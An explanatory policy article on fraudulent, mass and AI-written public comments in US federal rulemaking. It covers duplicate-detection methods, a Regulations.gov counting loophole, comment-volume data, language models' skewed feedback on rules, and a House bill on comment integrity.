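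To avoid comparing the full lists, the software uses a scrambling function to turn each run into a number, and keeps only the smallest number for each comment. The chance that two comments have the same smallest number equals their similarity. The software repeats this with 100 different functions, which gives each comment a list of 100 numbers. Two comments that are 64% similar will match on about 64 of them, and the software can quickly find comments whose lists partly agree.

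If a language model rewrites the sentence as "Rents will go up if this proposal for housing is adopted", the argument is the same, but the two versions share no three-word run, so their similarity is zero. The template Kao found in 2017 could still be detected because it drew on a limited stock of phrases. A model can write 20,000 letters with different openings, anecdotes and spelling mistakes at almost no cost.

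Software can instead group comments by meaning, which would put the two sentences together. But it would also group the landlord's eleven false letters with letters from eleven landlords who have the same worry and have never met. Similar meaning shows that people agree but not why, so an agency that treated it as evidence of a campaign would produce many false positives.

Grouping comments by meaning still helps an agency answer them, because it has to reply to each argument only once. AI paraphrasing therefore makes the number of comments less reliable, but it doesn't make the arguments much harder to answer if staff can sort them. According to Spangher and colleagues, at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments.

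A simpler filter would be to ignore short comments. Tran and colleagues did this in their research on AI regulation because they wanted to study the evidence that people cite. They removed 10,452 comments with attachments shorter than two pages, and individuals had written about 80% of those comments. If an agency used the same filter, most of the comments it excluded would be from ordinary people, while a language model could easily write two pages and get past it.

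### Inflated totals on Regulations.gov

Until September 2026, people could inflate the number of comments on Regulations.gov without using false names. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the form asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented. The website accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

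News reports had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules as a sign of public interest, but the agency had posted only 164,654. The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September and soon afterwards changed the label to make clear that the total includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals. A maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

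A large gap between comments received and comments posted can have an innocent cause. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, and its 2026 rule on protected waters shows 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. The two numbers were close for most of the 300 proposed rules that Marcum and Haddad sampled at random. A reporter or official quoting a total should find out whether it counts submissions, signatures or posted comments, and whether anyone has checked the names.

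### Are comment periods swamped?

Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. The FCC received 30.6 million of them, or 72%, and the net neutrality proceeding alone probably accounts for more than half of the total. This concentration suggests that the few famous cases make false and mass comments seem more widespread across agencies than they are.

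The other 43 agencies received about 11.7 million comments in ten years, or roughly 400 for each set of documents opened for comment. Most of these agencies receive fewer than that, because a few popular subjects attract hundreds of thousands of comments and raise the average. The Mine Safety and Health Administration received 869 comments in that decade. Most comment periods therefore don't attract too many comments to handle, and an expensive identity check on every comment would mainly burden people who comment on obscure rules. Agencies could reserve stronger checks for sudden rises in volume.

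These totals mostly describe the years before language models became cheap and capable. They don't measure how many comments AI wrote or how many names were false. And 2,000 comments could overwhelm a small agency that usually gets 20.

Spangher and colleagues also found signs that agencies engage with what people write. After grouping near-identical comments, they found an agency response to between 27% and 87% of the groups, depending on the agency. When an agency changed a provision that people had commented on, it had directly adopted the wording of about 11% of the matched comments, compared with 26% for newly added provisions. A language model made these judgments, and people who checked 70 of its reports of direct adoption agreed with 80% of them. Matching wording also doesn't prove that a comment caused the change, since the agency may have had the same idea.

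Tran and colleagues cite a less encouraging study of 854 rules, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Both findings can be true, because an agency may answer an argument carefully, reject it, and mention it mainly so that the rule survives in court.

### Whose views language models reproduce

Many people will reasonably use a chatbot to help them comment on a 200-page rule. Spangher and colleagues showed language models proposed rules, asked how each should change, and compared the answers with real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched a point people had made. The models tended to make broad criticisms, with fewer citations and less personal experience than people's comments.

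The models also agreed with some groups more than others. Most had the highest overlap with comments from government bodies, sharing up to 68% of their claims, and the lowest with comments from labour unions, sharing as few as 26%. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person did not remove the difference.

A warehouse worker who asks a chatbot what is wrong with a safety rule may therefore send the agency a comment closer to an official's view than to her union's. If thousands of workers do the same, the agency will receive thousands of comments from real people that understate what those people know. No identity check would detect this, but agencies could help by asking for information a model can't supply, such as what happened at the commenter's own workplace.

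The experiment is less informative about organised campaigns. A campaign's organisers tell the model which side to take and what to argue, so the letters will reflect the sponsor's view regardless of what the model would write by default.

### The 2021 advice to agencies

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) lists bot tests and duplicate-finding software among the tools it covers. The advice also encourages agencies to be open about how they handle such comments and to tell the public what kinds of comment would help most. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* adds that agencies should welcome a single comment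 with many signatures instead of many identical comments.

A joint letter is a good idea for honest campaigns because it saves staff from sorting copies and shows that the signatories are acting together. It doesn't verify the signatures, so an agency that wants to rely on their number still has to check a sample of them.

The advocacy group Free Press worried that an earlier draft would disparage genuine mass comments by discussing them alongside fraudulent ones. The objection has some force, because a person with two jobs may have time to sign a letter but not to write one, and signing is an honest way to take part.

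### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Congress has considered turning some of this advice into law. In 2026 Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced a bill on mass and computer-generated comments. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would have let an agency post one sample of a mass comment, with a note of how many similar ones it had received. The version that went to a committee vote in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), drops that option. It would require agencies to:

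- verify "to the greatest extent possible", when a comment arrives electronically, that a human being submitted it
- decide, where practicable, whether it is a mass comment, and label it if so
- adopt and publish a policy on computer-generated and mass comments within a year

The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance. The bill also states that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments, which it calls "a vital part of the regulatory process".

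The House Oversight Committee approved the bill on 22 July by 24 votes to 19. According to Legis1, the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour. This is the latest step listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), so the bill is not yet law.

The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) quotes the bill's supporters but none of the Democrats who voted against it. The committee's chairman, James Comer, said that agencies need flexibility to deal with large numbers of nearly identical comments. Higgins said that comments from false profiles compromise the process, and that he had changed the bill to meet the minority's concerns. Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* records that a colleague of Higgins spoke in favor of an earlier version in 2024, telling the House that posting a sample along with the number received would still show the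 volume of comments.

Dropping the sample option can make the few comments that say something new hard to find among thousands of copies. But it protects people whose names someone has stolen. Sarah Reeves could not have found the comment under her mother's name if the FCC had posted only one sample and a count of the copies. An agency could solve both problems by posting each letter once with a searchable list of its supposed signers.

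The bill's main weakness is that it tells agencies to check whether a human being submitted a comment but doesn't require them to find out whether the person named on it agreed. An employee of an advertising firm can upload 1.5 million comments in other people's names, and an agency could truthfully record that a human being submitted them. Email confirmation would come closer to showing whether the named people agreed, and the budget office could recommend it in its guidance.

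The labels could also mislead. The bill defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of "identical, or substantively identical" comments. A tenants' union that openly sends many copies of one letter will get the label, while a company that has a language model rewrite its letter 20,000 times may avoid it. Readers could easily mistake the unlabelled comments for independent opinions.

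### Weighing a campaign

An agency can handle most campaigns without finding out how many of the names are real. It can identify the arguments, answer each once, and explain that it did not treat the number of comments as a measure of support.

India's telecoms regulator did something similar. In December 2015 Facebook urged its Indian users to send the regulator a ready-made message supporting Free Basics, a service that gave free access to selected websites. The regulator had asked the public specific questions about whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different content. It objected that the messages did not answer them, and in February 2016 it banned such pricing. Although the campaign had reached many real people, the regulator could reasonably decide that their messages did little to help answer its questions.

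If the number of comments matters, for example because board members say it persuaded them, the agency should check a sample before the vote. It should also ask the organiser who paid for the campaign and how people agreed to take part. The organiser's consent records are not enough on their own, because James found that one firm in the net neutrality campaign had fabricated nearly all of its records in at least three other campaigns.

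The agency should also give people a quick way to disown a comment made in their name. It can mark the comment as disputed while it checks the complaint, since an opponent could otherwise remove genuine comments by pretending to be their authors. If several people disown comments from the same campaign, the agency has good reason to check a sample of the rest.
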